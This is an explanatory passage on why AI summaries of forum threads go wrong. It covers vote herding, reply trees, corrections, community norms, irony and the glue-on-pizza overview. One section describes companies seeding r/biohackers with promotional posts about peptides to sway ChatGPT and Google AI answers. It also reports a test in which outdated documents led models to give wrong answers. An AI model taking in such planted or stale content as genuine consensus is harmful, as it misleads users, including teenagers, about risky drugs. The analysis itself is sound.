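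An experiment that shows readers details about the speakers would have to use the real details of the people who wrote the answers. Hovland and Weiss attached every source to articles on both sides of its question, so trusting Oppenheimer could not bring the students closer to the truth. This isolated the effect of a name well, but on a real forum electricians may well be right about wiring more often than strangers are. If an experiment assigned flair at random, readers who sensibly trusted electricians about wiring would appear biased.

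Researchers need a separate test for prejudice, in which they keep the comment and the credentials the same and change only whether the name suggests, say, a man or a woman. To separate the effects of competence, stake and experience, they could attribute the same comment about the knee operation to a surgeon, a surgeon paid by the implant's maker, or a patient. They could also measure how much turning testimony into a general claim misleads readers by giving each group one of the four knee sentences and asking how many patients in 100 would still be numb after a year. Asking again four weeks later would show whether "one user reports" still made readers more cautious, or whether they remembered only the numbness.

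## What do votes tell a reader?

A comment's score gives readers a rough idea of how other people received it. That can save readers a lot of work, because hundreds of people may already have compared the answers in a thread. But people vote for many reasons besides accuracy, and they can often see how others voted before them.

### What a score counts

People upvote a comment because they agree with it, because it helped them or because it made them laugh, and the site adds all these votes together. Some votes reward things few people would call quality. The Engaging News Project's *10 Things We Learned by Analyzing 9 Million Comments*, a study of comments on the New York Times website, found that visitors recommended comments containing partisanship and incivility.

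Downvotes are no easier to interpret. Glenski and Weninger (2016) note in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* that Reddit discourages people from downvoting posts unless they are spam, off-topic or otherwise improper, but members can still downvote to disagree. Subtracting downvotes from upvotes also hides how divided the voters were. A comment with 10 upvotes and no downvotes has a score of 10, and so does one with 510 upvotes and 500 downvotes, although voters were almost evenly split on the second. Reddit stopped showing the separate totals in 2014.

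A score also depends on how many people saw the comment. Roughly,

score ≈ readers × (share who upvote − share who downvote).

A comment read by 10,000 people scores 500 if upvotes exceed downvotes by 5% of readers. A comment read by 200 people scores only 40 even though its margin, 20%, is four times as large.

A comment's score also affects how many people read it. Reddit ranks replies to the same post or comment largely by votes. When Glenski and Weninger studied the site, it showed only the first 200 comments in a thread by default, though popular threads often had thousands. An early comment can therefore collect votes while it has little competition, and a late one may start so far down that hardly anyone sees it. Most comments in their data never received a vote. In the invented heater thread, the 3 points for "Works fine" might mean that readers rejected it or that few saw it.

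In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) directly measured the effect of a post's position. They showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of the site's popular feed and asked them to pick posts they would like to read. Participants who were given the same ten posts saw them in rotated orders. A post in the lower half of the feed had about 40% lower odds of being picked than the same post at the top. Fewer than 5% of participants said position had influenced them. Chan and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people voted on 73% of posts without reading the content, so a post's score may largely reflect its headline.

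### What 101 independent voters can do

The best argument for trusting votes comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose that 101 people vote on a question with one right and one wrong answer. Each has a 60% chance of being right, and nobody's vote affects anyone else's. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, so the chance of a correct majority is

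$$P=\sum_{k=51}^{101}\binom{101}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{101-k}\approx 0.98.$$

Each term in the sum is the chance that exactly *k* voters are right. On average, about 61 of the 101 voters are right, and the number is usually within about five of that, so it rarely drops as low as 50. Although each voter is right only 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% of the time in the group of 101.

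The result depends on voters judging independently. If the other 100 voters all copy the first, the vote is unanimous but right only 60% of the time. If just 20 copy the first voter and the other 80 judge for themselves, the majority is right about 71% of the time instead of 98%. When the first voter is wrong, so are the 20 who copied, and at least 51 of the remaining 80 must be right for the majority to be right. That happens only about 29% of the time.

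The majority's accuracy also depends on whether each voter does better than chance. If each of the 101 independent voters has a 40% chance of being right, as might happen with a popular myth, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

Unlike the voters in Condorcet's election, forum members choose whether to vote, can vote for several comments, and aren't asked which comment is true. His calculation therefore can't turn a score into a probability, but it does explain why researchers have tried so hard to find out how much voters copy one another.

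### Planted votes and parallel charts

Good comments attract upvotes anyway, so a comment that keeps gaining votes doesn't prove that voters are copying each other. To separate the effect of copying from that of quality, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor ran an experiment, published in 2013, on a news-sharing site similar to Reddit that they could not name for legal reasons. For five months, they randomly gave each new comment one upvote, one downvote or no vote. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. People viewed them more than 10 million times and rated them more than 308,000 times, according to Live Science's *Why Positive Online Ratings Hold Surprising Sway*.

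An upvote added by researchers made the next person to see a comment 32% more likely to upvote it, and raised the comment's final rating by 25% on average. This is herding, in which people follow earlier votes instead of their own judgment. An added downvote attracted more downvotes, but it also attracted upvotes from people who seemed to be correcting it, and the two effects cancelled out.

Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, writes that the team concluded that an upvote had changed some people's opinions. They found little evidence for another possible explanation, that an upvote draws more enthusiastic people to vote. Herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or "fun".

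An earlier experiment shows how herding can affect a whole market. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. Others also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts that started at zero.

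A song's share of downloads varied across the eight worlds more than chance differences between listeners could explain, which suggests that the counts influenced which songs became hits. The gap between hits and flops was also wider in all eight worlds than among people who saw no counts. Both effects grew when the researchers listed the songs in order of downloads instead of arranging them at random.

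Quality still mattered. Salganik and colleagues measured it by each song's popularity among people who saw no counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. A forum thread resembles one of these eight worlds, but readers have no parallel versions to compare it with.

Glenski and Weninger cast experimental votes on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014. Four days after each vote, they checked the score and subtracted their own vote. The table shows their results beside those from the news-sharing site.

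| | Comments on the news-sharing site | Posts on Reddit | Comments on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the experiment | 101,281 | 93,019 | 96,486 |
| Average effect of one upvote | +25% | +11% | No clear change |
| Average effect of one downvote | No clear change | −5% | −37% |

The two studies found nearly opposite results for comments, possibly because the sites order comments differently. The news-sharing site listed comments by time, so a planted vote could change what people thought of a comment but not its position. On Reddit, a single early downvote may push a comment out of the first 200, so that nobody sees it and votes it back up. Glenski and Weninger suggest this explanation but couldn't test it because they did not record each comment's position. A few very large scores also strongly affect the Reddit averages, so the exact percentages are less certain than they look.

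Readers should therefore treat scores as coarse measurements. In the heater thread, the electrician scored 412 points and the garage owner 290, but that order might easily have been reversed. Luck alone is less likely to explain the gap between 412 and 3, though a very late comment could end up that far behind.

### Whether the number itself persuades people

Scores might also affect people who never vote. *The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008) offers a theory of how this could happen. MAIN stands for four features of digital media that can affect how believable content seems: modality (the form of the content, such as text or video), agency (who or what appears to be its source), interactivity and navigability. In Sundar's account, a feature puts a cue on the screen, the cue brings a rule of thumb to mind, and the reader judges the content by that rule, often without noticing.

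Scores belong under agency because they make the crowd look like a source. The number beside a comment is a cue that triggers what Sundar calls the bandwagon heuristic, the rule that if other people think something is good, I should think so too. The comment then seems more credible, regardless of its content.

Sundar supports this with an earlier experiment, run with Clifford Nass, in which people read identical online news stories. The researchers told them that news editors, a computer, other users or the readers themselves had selected the stories. Readers liked the stories more and rated their quality higher when they believed other users had selected them than when they credited editors or themselves. This result fits the bandwagon heuristic, but the experiment varied who had chosen the stories, while a score also shows how many people approved.

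Chan and colleagues ran a closer test in their experiment on Reddit's popular feed. Half the versions showed each post's upvotes and number of comments, and half hid them. Showing the numbers had no detectable effect on which posts people picked, or on how relevant, misleading or well made they thought the posts were. But all the posts had already reached the top of a popular feed, so participants may have learned little from the numbers that they had not already assumed. The estimate for picking posts was also imprecise, ranging from a 23% decrease in the odds to a 63% increase.

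In *Do Bandwagon Cues Affect Credibility Perceptions?*, Wang, Chu and Huang (2023) pooled 161 results from 41 studies and found that signs of popularity, such as likes, made messages slightly more credible. The effect was stronger for marketing messages and when the source was not an expert, as is the case for most people on most forums.

If these averages apply to forums, hiding a comment's score will usually have little effect on how much a reader believes the comment. Readers lose more when an AI tool combines comments without their scores, because they cannot tell a view that hundreds of members endorsed from one that nobody endorsed.

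### A tally of the heater thread

The invented summary reported that users "mostly favour" the extension cord because it counted the joke as a yes and weighted every comment equally. The table shows apparent support for the idea with and without each mistake.

| | Each comment counts once | Each comment counts by its score |
|---|---|---|
| Joke read as a yes | 4 of 6 comments (67%) | 550 of 1,252 points (44%) |
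| Joke read as a warning | 3 of 6 comments (50%) | 40 of 1,252 points (3%) |

If the tool corrects only one of these mistakes, the community looks divided. When it counts the scores but misreads the joke, it gives 510 points to the wrong side. When it recognizes the joke but ignores the scores, it finds a three-to-three tie. The tally matches what someone reading the page would conclude only if the tool corrects both mistakes, in which case 1,212 of the 1,252 points go to comments against the idea.

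The same member could have upvoted the electrician, the garage owner and the joke, so the 1,212 points might have come from little more than 510 voters. Some of them may have enjoyed the joke without having any view about heaters. The conclusion still holds without the joke, because 702 of the remaining 742 points belong to the two comments that warn against the plan.

The tally shows what the community thinks, but it doesn't prove that the plan is dangerous. Votes are therefore good evidence for a claim like "users mostly favour", even when the community has its facts wrong.

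### When the score misleads

Readers are sometimes better off without the score. In an experiment described in *Twitter and Endorsed (Fake) News* (2022), people found fake news on Twitter more credible when it had more likes, comments and retweets. Hiding those numbers would have made their judgments more accurate. The experiment can't show whether hiding them is a good general policy, because the same numbers might help people recognize true stories.

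Old advice on forums causes a similar problem. Suppose someone on a programming forum recommended changing a setting in 2019, and the answer earned 600 points. Five years later, an update made that setting unsafe. Someone posted a warning underneath, but it earned only 8 points because few people still visited the thread. A tool that weighted the two comments by score would repeat the old advice, while one that ignored the scores and compared the dates and reasons would be more likely to get it right.

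The gain disappears if the tool has already used the scores to choose its sources, as Goyal and colleagues' audit suggests Reddit Answers may do. The 8-point warning may then never reach the language model. Herding would still affect the answer, but readers wouldn't see the scores that might have made them suspicious.

### Comments written for AI answers

Herding can spoil a vote even when everyone is honest, and the problem is worse when some participants are selling something. In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental ways to improve the body, banned new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, which some people inject to build muscle or slow ageing. PPC Land (2026) reports that members can still discuss both subjects in weekly threads.

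The moderators said that companies selling these products were posting in the subreddit to influence the answers of tools such as ChatGPT and Google's AI search. In their announcement, quoted in 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, the moderators also blamed a surge of interest in peptides and a flood of AI-written material. Their account is based on what they saw in their own community. Neither they nor the reporters measured how many posts came from sellers or how often those posts changed an AI answer.

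The possible harm is serious. Some peptides, such as insulin, are approved and well-studied drugs, but researchers have tested others only in animals. The moderators told 404 Media that teenagers were asking about compounds that might make them taller, and that sellers were trying to sell to young people.

Votes give a forum some protection, because members can downvote the advertisements they recognize. But they may well upvote a promotional comment that reads like a sincere recommendation. Sellers can vote too, and a small group of them could change the result. In the earlier example of 101 voters, if 20 always back the wrong answer and the other 81 are each right 60% of the time, the chance of a correct majority falls from 98% to about one in three. When 20 voters instead copied an honest first voter, the chance fell only to 71%, because that voter was usually right.

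Moderators can remove what voters miss. Reddit told 404 Media that it uses human reviewers and automated tools against this kind of content, and gives moderators tools of their own. One r/biohackers moderator said that spotting the promotions had largely become pattern recognition, and worried about punishing innocent members. This helps explain why the moderators restricted a whole subject instead of judging each post. The restriction also means that honest members can no longer freely start their own threads about peptides.

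An AI summary can bypass both defences. A tool may collect a comment before anyone has downvoted or removed it, and keep using that copy. If it drops the scores, a recommendation that members voted down looks the same as one they endorsed. If it leaves out replies, readers won't see that someone asked whether the commenter worked for the company. And if the model treats repetition as support, several comments from one seller can look like agreement among several customers.

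Someone who opens r/biohackers today can learn that its moderators distrust posts about peptides. A summary that attributes a recommendation to "users on r/biohackers" gives it the community's reputation but leaves out that warning. The ban doesn't apply to older threads, which AI tools may already have copied.

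## What does the order of replies add?

A reply can explain what was wrong with a comment, while a downvote shows only that somebody disliked it. Replies also record what happened after a comment appeared, such as whether its writer took it back. If an AI tool drops the reply tree, it loses this history and many replies stop making sense.

### What a reply tree carries

Suppose the invented heater thread went on for a while. The first reply below was already in it, and the other three are new.

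| Reply | Comment it answers | What the reply does | How it reads alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That is how my garage burned." | "Done it for years." | Corrects a bad idea | A fire with no cause |
| "All of them." | "Which heaters do you mean?" | Answers a follow-up question | Meaningless |
| "Ignore this, mine turned out to be a fan." | "Works fine.", by the same person | Retracts an earlier comment | A remark about a fan |
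| "Fair enough, I've stopped." | "That is how my garage burned." | Reports a change of mind | Someone has stopped something |

The person who wrote "Done it for years" later replied that they had stopped. A summary that includes the boast but leaves out the reply attributes to them an opinion they no longer hold.

The tree also shows part of the order of events, because a reply always comes after the comment it answers. It can't show which of two separate branches came first, or whether either is ten years old. Readers need dates for that, and a summary without dates can cause the time collapse described earlier.

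### Corrections from other users

Emily Vraga and Leticia Bode have run several experiments on whether corrections change the minds of people who only read the exchange. For *See Something, Say Something*, Bode and Vraga (2018) built a simulated Facebook feed containing false information about the Zika virus. In one version, an algorithm added news stories with the correct information, and in another, other users posted them. Vraga and Bode later cited research on Zika as evidence that onlookers update their beliefs when they see someone correct a false claim.

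In a 2017 experiment reported in *Using expert sources to correct health misinformation in social media*, Vraga and Bode found that one correction from another user did not reduce false beliefs, but one from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) did. The order of the corrections also mattered. According to a summary by Flynn and Li, a user's correction that repeated the CDC's slightly weakened the effect.

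Vraga and Bode (2021), in *Addressing COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media Preemptively and Responsively*, varied who shared a correction and where it appeared. They showed 1,596 people a Facebook feed. In four versions, it included a World Health Organization (WHO) graphic explaining that a hot bath does not raise body temperature or prevent COVID-19. Either the WHO or an unknown user shared the graphic, and it appeared either as a separate post or as a reply to someone who recommended hot baths. All four versions weakened the belief that hot baths raise body temperature, by 0.26 to 0.46 points on a five-point scale, and three still had an effect about a week later. None had an immediate effect on the belief that baths prevent COVID-19, which most participants already doubted.

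The graphic worked about as well on its own as it did in a reply, probably because it named the myth it was correcting. "That is how my garage burned" makes sense only if readers can see which comment it replies to. The WHO label on the graphic may also have helped the unknown user. But a correction can be misread if it has no parent comment to answer. In *Correcting What's True*, Vraga and Bode (2025) advise people not to share a false story to debunk it, because audiences assume that sharing is an endorsement.

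Readers also respond to corrections that are wrong. In *Social corrections act as a double-edged sword*, Stoeckel, Stöckli and colleagues (2024) showed 6,621 people in Britain, Italy and Germany a mix of true and false news posts, some with user comments calling the post false. In most versions, these comments lowered perceived accuracy by 0.10 to 0.16 points for false posts and by 0.07 to 0.17 points for true posts. More likes, more comments or a supporting link made no consistent difference. Participants seem to have reacted more to the presence of an objection than to its quality.

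A summary that leaves out replies therefore hides false corrections from readers as well as true ones. Whether that helps or harms readers more depends on how often the corrections on a forum are right. These experiments can't measure that, because the researchers chose which posts to correct.

### Outdated answers and late corrections

On the programming site Stack Overflow, many corrections appear in the comments under an answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, searched those comments for words such as "deprecated" and "outdated" and found 52,177 answers that someone had apparently flagged as obsolete. A quarter of the first sample they checked by hand were false positives, so they kept sampling until they had 669 confirmed cases.

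Users updated the answer in only 20.5% of the confirmed cases and added a new one in 6.3%, taking an average of 118 days to do either. But comments supplied an updated solution in 44.8% of cases.

A date on each answer would have helped with only some of these cases. Across the full set, users flagged 58.4% of the answers within 24 hours, which suggests the advice was already obsolete when posted. Someone who saw only a recent date would have had no reason to doubt it. A comment can also show readers when older advice still suits them, for example by naming the software version in which something changed. Zhang and colleagues judged that 63.8% of the obsolete answers were still usable, mostly by people with older software.

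*Reading Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), by four of the same researchers, covers comments of every kind. Of 3,000 sampled comments, 17.3% pointed out a weakness in the answer. Of all comments on accepted answers, 77.1% arrived after the answer was accepted. At most 14.1% of answers with comments were edited after receiving one. In one case, an asker accepted an answer in July 2010 and the correction appeared in March 2013. The correction has a score of 1,135, compared with 376 for the answer.

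Few corrections stand out clearly. *Are Comments on Stack Overflow Well Organized for Easy Retrieval by Developers* (2021) reports that 87% of comments have a score of zero and that the site hides 4.4 million comments by default. A tool that favoured high scores would miss most comments. *RAG-Reflect* (2026), a paper on software that uses comments to repair answers, says developers can follow outdated advice even though someone has already posted the correct information underneath.

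*Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4.1, and found that an outdated document can make a model give a wrong answer to a question it answers correctly without any document. The models followed up-to-date documents almost every time, but they were bad at recognizing when a document had expired. Stronger models have appeared since these tests.

### Whether models can follow a whole thread

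Giving a model the replies helps only if it can follow them. The benchmark *LongSocialBench* (Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,462 multiple-choice questions about 94 complete discussions. The discussions come from Hacker News, Stack Exchange and r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The median discussion has about 73,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel. Twenty people wrote the questions, and someone else answered each one without seeing the intended answer. Liu and colleagues removed 91 questions on which they could not settle a disagreement.

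The questions cover six abilities. The table shows the average accuracy of 18 models that received the full thread with its reply links. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Ability | What the model must work out | Plain prompt | Told to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local meaning | What one comment is doing | 59.8% | 61.7% |
| Reply pairs | How a reply relates to the comment it answers | 50.7% | 57.4% |
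| Collective structure | How positions divide across part of a thread | 40.8% | 40.1% |
| Change over time | Where an exchange changes direction | 43.0% | 42.8% |
| Participant profile | How one person behaves across many comments | 42.7% | 46.9% |
| Differences between branches | What varies from one sub-discussion to another | 38.6% | 41.1% |

With the plain prompt, the 18 models averaged 43.9% over all the questions. This score and all the overall scores below count every question equally. Some abilities have more questions than others, so 43.9% is not the average of the six rows.

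Step-by-step reasoning helped with reply pairs but not with collective structure, which a tool needs to understand to write "users mostly favour".

Five graduate students averaged 72.4% on a sample of 150 questions, with individual scores between 70.0% and 74.7%. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 63.0% with a prompt that told it to rule out wrong options first. When Liu and colleagues drew samples of 150 questions with the same mix, Opus averaged 65.4% using whichever prompt did best on each sample. The gap between the best model and human readers may therefore be closer to seven points than nine, although choosing the prompt after seeing the results inflates the model's score.

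These scores are an indirect guide to AI summaries because choosing the right option doesn't show that a model can write a faithful paragraph. The options also made the task easier, as accuracy fell by 7.6 points when models had to answer in their own words. All the threads are in English. The strongest models of late 2026 were not tested, so today's best tools may follow threads well enough to score above 63.0%.

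### A question about billboards

One question concerns a Hacker News discussion of macOS Tahoe, an Apple redesign that made windows harder to resize. A commenter proposes that users crowdfund billboards in Cupertino, where Apple has its headquarters, to tell the company how badly it missed. Ten people reply directly. The question asks how many endorse the idea, how many push back and how many change the subject. The options are:

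- A: five, three and two
- B: six, two and two
- C: three, five and two
- D: four, four and two

A model has to find the proposal and separate its ten direct replies from the rest of the thread, including replies to those replies. Then it has to classify each one. Five join in, for example by pledging $25, quoting the price of an electronic billboard on Highway 101 or joking about what it should say. Three object that the money should go to open-source projects, that outside pressure won't change Apple, or that Cupertino may not have any billboards. Two give an opinion of the redesign and ignore the proposal. The answer is A.

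Misreading one comment is enough to produce the wrong answer. A model that interprets a joking endorsement as an objection arrives at D, and one that interprets a rhetorical objection as support arrives at B. The heater summary made the same kind of mistake by counting the fire-brigade joke as a yes.

### Single comments and whole branches

Many RAG systems would not show a model all ten replies. Liu and colleagues imitated several ways of selecting text and compared them with the full thread.

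| What the model had to work with | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The 20 single comments that best matched the question | 37.2% |
| The 50 single comments that best matched the question | 39.0% |
| The largest branches of the reply tree | 41.1% |
| Comments or branches that a model selected as relevant | 42.1% |
| The full thread | 43.9% |
| The relevant region, as marked by the question's author | 55.0% |

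Retrieving single comments hurt partly because the search missed most of the evidence. Of the comments that the question's author had cited, only about 20% appeared in the top 20 results and about 31% in the top 50. Replies often share few words with the comment they answer. A pledge of $25 towards a billboard might not contain the word "billboard", so a search for billboards could easily miss it. When the search did find a reply, it could still leave out the comment needed to understand it.

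Keeping whole branches solves the second problem. It helped only a little here, probably in large part because of how the researchers chose the branches. They took those with the most comments, regardless of the question, and would have chosen a long quarrel elsewhere in the thread over ten short replies about a billboard, so the 41.1% doesn't measure how well relevant branches would work. The 55.0% is a better sign of how much a good choice helps, but it relied on the question's author to identify the region. When models had to do that themselves, the average was only 44.9%.

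*Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) reports a similar result for chatbots that remember long conversations. Matching individual messages made it easier to find relevant material, but the model was less accurate when given only those messages than when given whole segments on one topic. The equivalent for a forum would be to search for single comments and then give the model the branch around each one.

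That works only if the tool still has the reply links, because models are unreliable at reconstructing them. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify Conversation Threads in Collaborative Learning* (2025) asked models to sort transcripts of group discussions into threads. Average accuracy reached only about 50% to 65%, even when the models worked through each transcript in short overlapping sections. Those models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, are now old, so newer ones may do better.

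### Finding the replies and judging them

Even with the relevant region, the 18 models got almost half the questions wrong. To find out why, Liu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 two kinds of help on 510 questions from 30 threads: the relevant region, and each comment's correct label under the question's rule, such as "endorses" or "pushes back" in the billboard case.

| Help given | Accuracy |
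|---|---|
| None | 63.1% |
| The relevant region | 66.7% |
| A label for each comment | 81.4% |
| Both | 98.6% |

The labels alone raised accuracy by 18.3 points and the region alone by 3.6, so this model had more trouble judging the comments than finding them. Together they added 35.5 points, more than the sum of the separate gains. This is expected if a model needs both, because labels don't show which replies to count, and having the right ten replies doesn't help a model that misreads several of them.

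The two aids nearly supply the answer, so the 98.6% is less impressive than it looks. With them, the billboard question only requires counting ten labels. When Opus had to list and label the comments itself before adding them up, it scored 70.0%, which is better than 63.1% but far below the 98.6% it reached with correct labels.

In a review of 50 questions that Opus got wrong even when given the relevant region, 60% of the errors came from applying the question's rule incorrectly and 16% from misreading the structure of the thread. A summary tool could therefore keep every reply link and still report the wrong balance of opinion.

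### Shuffled threads

Liu and colleagues also kept every comment in a thread but shuffled their order. Average accuracy was 40.4%, 3.5 points below the score for the full thread. This small drop does not by itself show that the order of replies hardly matters.

The conclusion looks weaker beside another of their tests, in which models saw only the question, without the thread or the answer options, and averaged 38.0%. Adding the options and the thread in its proper order raised the average by only about six points, to 43.9%, and shuffling removed more than half of that gain. These comparisons are rough because the question-only and shuffling tests used subsets of the questions, while the 43.9% covers all of them.

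The small loss is better evidence about the models than about the threads. As a group, the models got little out of the discussions in any order, so their scores had little room to fall. An average over 18 models could also hide a large loss among the few that followed the threads well. It is also unclear whether shuffling destroyed the reply tree, because a capable model could have worked out who was answering whom if each comment kept its reply link. The human readers never saw the shuffled threads, and their scores might have fallen much further.

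Summaries can also score well on common tests without using the original order. Olabisi, Mitra and Agrawal (2026) designed the summarizer in *ThreadSumm* to ignore this order because they found that timestamps and similar data are often unavailable. Their system breaks a discussion into single statements, has a model arrange them into a logical sequence, then writes and compares several drafts. On 250 Reddit threads, GPT-4 Turbo scored 50.3 on an automatic test of factual consistency with this system, up from 36.5 with a simple request for a summary.

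That test checks whether questions about the summary get the same answers from the source. The phrase "one mentions a garage fire" would probably pass, because someone in the heater thread does mention one, even though the summary omits that this comment was a reply to "Done it for years".

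## How do a community's norms change what a comment means?

Readers rely on a community's norms to work out what a comment means, so a language model that doesn't know them could misread a comment even if it has every reply in the thread, in the right order. Forum members rarely spell these norms out. They expect one another to know whether jokes are welcome, whether a complaint is a request for help, and what counts as evidence.

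Suppose someone comments, "Burn it down and start again." The table shows how regulars might understand this in four invented communities.

| Community | What the comment answers | What regulars understand |
|---|---|---|
| Programming forum | A page of tangled code | Serious advice to rewrite the code |
| Home-repair forum that likes dry jokes | A photo of an ugly bathroom | A joke |
| Support forum where people vent about relatives | A story about a ruined wedding | Sympathy, with no action proposed |
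| Prairie restoration forum | A question about an overgrown field | Literal advice to use fire |

The summary "some users recommend burning it down and starting again" would repeat the words accurately in all four cases but mislead readers about the bathroom and the wedding.

### Shared norms and local ones

Written rules cover only some of a community's norms. In *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance*, Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues (2018) studied the rules of 100,000 subreddits and found that they varied by community but shared some features across the site. About half of all subreddits had no explicit rules.

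In *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) looked for norms in the comments moderators removed. They saved Reddit comments as people posted them and checked a day later which ones moderators had taken down. This gave them 2.8 million removed comments from 100 large subreddits, covering May 2016 to March 2017.

For each of 100 subreddits, the researchers trained a classifier, a program that learned to predict which comments the subreddit's moderators would remove. They then ran every classifier on all the removed comments to estimate, for example, whether r/science would have removed a comment posted on r/funny. They grouped subreddits whose classifiers tended to agree. Three people then read samples of the comments and named the norm that each set seemed to break.

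| Type of norm | Where moderators enforce it | Number found | Examples of what they remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro | Almost everywhere | 8 | Personal attacks, racist and homophobic abuse |
| Meso | In some groups of subreddits | 21 | Jokes and sarcasm, personal anecdotes, comments that only say thanks |
| Micro | In a single, unusual subreddit | 15 | Half-remembered school science on r/askscience |

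Local norms matter most for interpreting a comment. A group of 22 subreddits, including r/science, r/AskHistorians, r/legaladvice and r/DIY, had a norm against attempts at humour. The invented heater thread is on a forum whose members enjoy jokes, but moderators on r/DIY might have deleted the joke about the fire brigade.

Readers can take "Sure, go ahead" more seriously on a strict forum, where moderators delete jokes, than on a relaxed one that allows them. Suppose ten people write it sincerely on each forum and ten write it as a joke. On the relaxed forum, 50% of these comments are sincere. If the strict forum's moderators delete nine of the ten jokes, 10 of the remaining 11 comments are sincere, or 91%. Because the words are the same on both forums, a model without information about the norm can't tell the two situations apart.

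Norms also determine what counts as evidence. The moderators of r/askscience remove personal anecdotes, so their absence doesn't mean that nobody had the experience. Moderators of r/AskReddit removed comments that used Wikipedia links as support, although no written rule forbade it. Moderators of r/creepyPMs, a support forum, removed comments that argued with or criticized earlier posters, so a tool would be wrong to infer from a lack of objections there that users agreed.

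These norms are inferences from removed comments, and some are doubtful. The classifiers averaged 71.4% on F1, a standard measure of accuracy, so they misclassified many comments. The three readers couldn't identify a norm for 32 of the 100 topics they examined, partly because they saw the removed comments without the surrounding conversation. Even the norms they named can be doubtful. Their example of "excessive hedging" is a retort about what other people had meant, and moderators may have removed it just to stop a quarrel. The data is also about ten years old, and the communities may have changed since.

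### How readers recognize irony

Irony relies heavily on shared premises because the writer means something other than the literal meaning of the words, and often the opposite. Many ironic remarks depend on knowledge that only one social group has, according to *The Iron(ic) Melting Pot* (2023), a review of research on humour, irony and sarcasm.

In *Humans Require Context to Infer Ironic Intent (so Computers Probably do, too)*, Wallace, Choe and colleagues (2014) tested how often readers need context to tell whether a comment is ironic. Three undergraduates judged which sentences were ironic in 3,020 Reddit comments from six subreddits about politics, religion and technology. They first saw each comment alone, and could then ask for context such as the thread around it or the web page under discussion.

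On average, the students asked for context on 30% of comments, though one did so for only 12% and another for 56%. The odds that at least one student would ask for context were about 4.5 times as high for comments that someone eventually labelled ironic as for other comments. Seeing the context also led one student to change their label on 86 comments from ironic to sincere.

One comment began "Great idea on the talkathon Cruz" and added that Senator Ted Cruz had made the Republicans look sane. All three students asked for context. The comment was on r/conservative, which suggested sincere praise from a fellow conservative. But the commenter had repeatedly criticized Cruz in earlier comments, and all three students decided it was ironic. The community's name was misleading here, and a model given the subreddit but not the speaker might have become more confident in the wrong interpretation.

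Nobody asked the commenters what they had meant, so the study shows what readers rely on but not whether they understood the comments correctly. The students also often disagreed with each other, with agreement averaging 0.34 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

The claim about computers in the paper's title rests on a simple program that looked for particular words, word pairs and punctuation. The program made more mistakes on comments for which students had wanted context, but this is weak evidence about today's language models. *RAM-SD* (2026), which proposes a new sarcasm detector, notes that large language models now perform best but still have trouble with cultural nuance. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a survey, concludes that bigger models won't necessarily understand sarcasm that depends on culture or context. It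 also cites a benchmark on which sarcasm detection transferred poorly from the English used in countries where it is the main first language to the English used in countries where it is mostly a second language.

Neither remark shows how much context would help a current model interpret a comment. To measure that, researchers could give one model the same comments alone, then with the subreddit's name, then with the thread and the author's history. The test would need plenty of sincere comments, because a model that treated every comment on a joking forum as a likely joke would catch more jokes but also dismiss good advice. Context may not be enough. In the LongSocialBench tests, models that had the whole thread identified a single comment's function only about 60% of the time.

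### Glue on pizza

The best-known misreading of a forum joke is Google's AI overview that suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to give it "more tackiness". The suggestion came from a comment by a Reddit user called Fucksmith, according to 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith to Tell Its Users*. Someone who found the comment on Reddit would have seen that name, a strong hint that it wasn't serious cooking advice. The overview presented the glue as just another tip.

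Google said that AI Overviews generally don't make things up. It blamed errors on misread queries, misread nuances of language and a shortage of good pages on some subjects. Its example of a shortage was the query "How many rocks should I eat?", which practically nobody had asked before screenshots of the answer spread. One of the few pages on the subject was a piece of satire that a geological software company had republished on its website. The company had therefore moved the joke to a serious setting before any AI system used it.

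Google made more than a dozen technical changes. It limited the use of satire and user-written advice in overviews, improved its detection of nonsensical queries that shouldn't get an overview, restricted overviews for types of queries where they had not helped, and refined when they appear for health questions.

The glue advice later reappeared, this time sourced from news articles about the original mistake. 9to5Google reported that a developer, Colin McMillen, had found that the search "how much glue to add to pizza" produced an overview recommending glue. The Verge got the same result, but by the time 9to5Google tried the query, no overview appeared.

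Journalists had quoted the advice to show how bad it was. Readers know that, by the norms of news, a reporter who quotes a claim isn't necessarily endorsing it. A filter for forum humour would not have helped, because the articles were serious and accurate.

### Bricks in Sacramento

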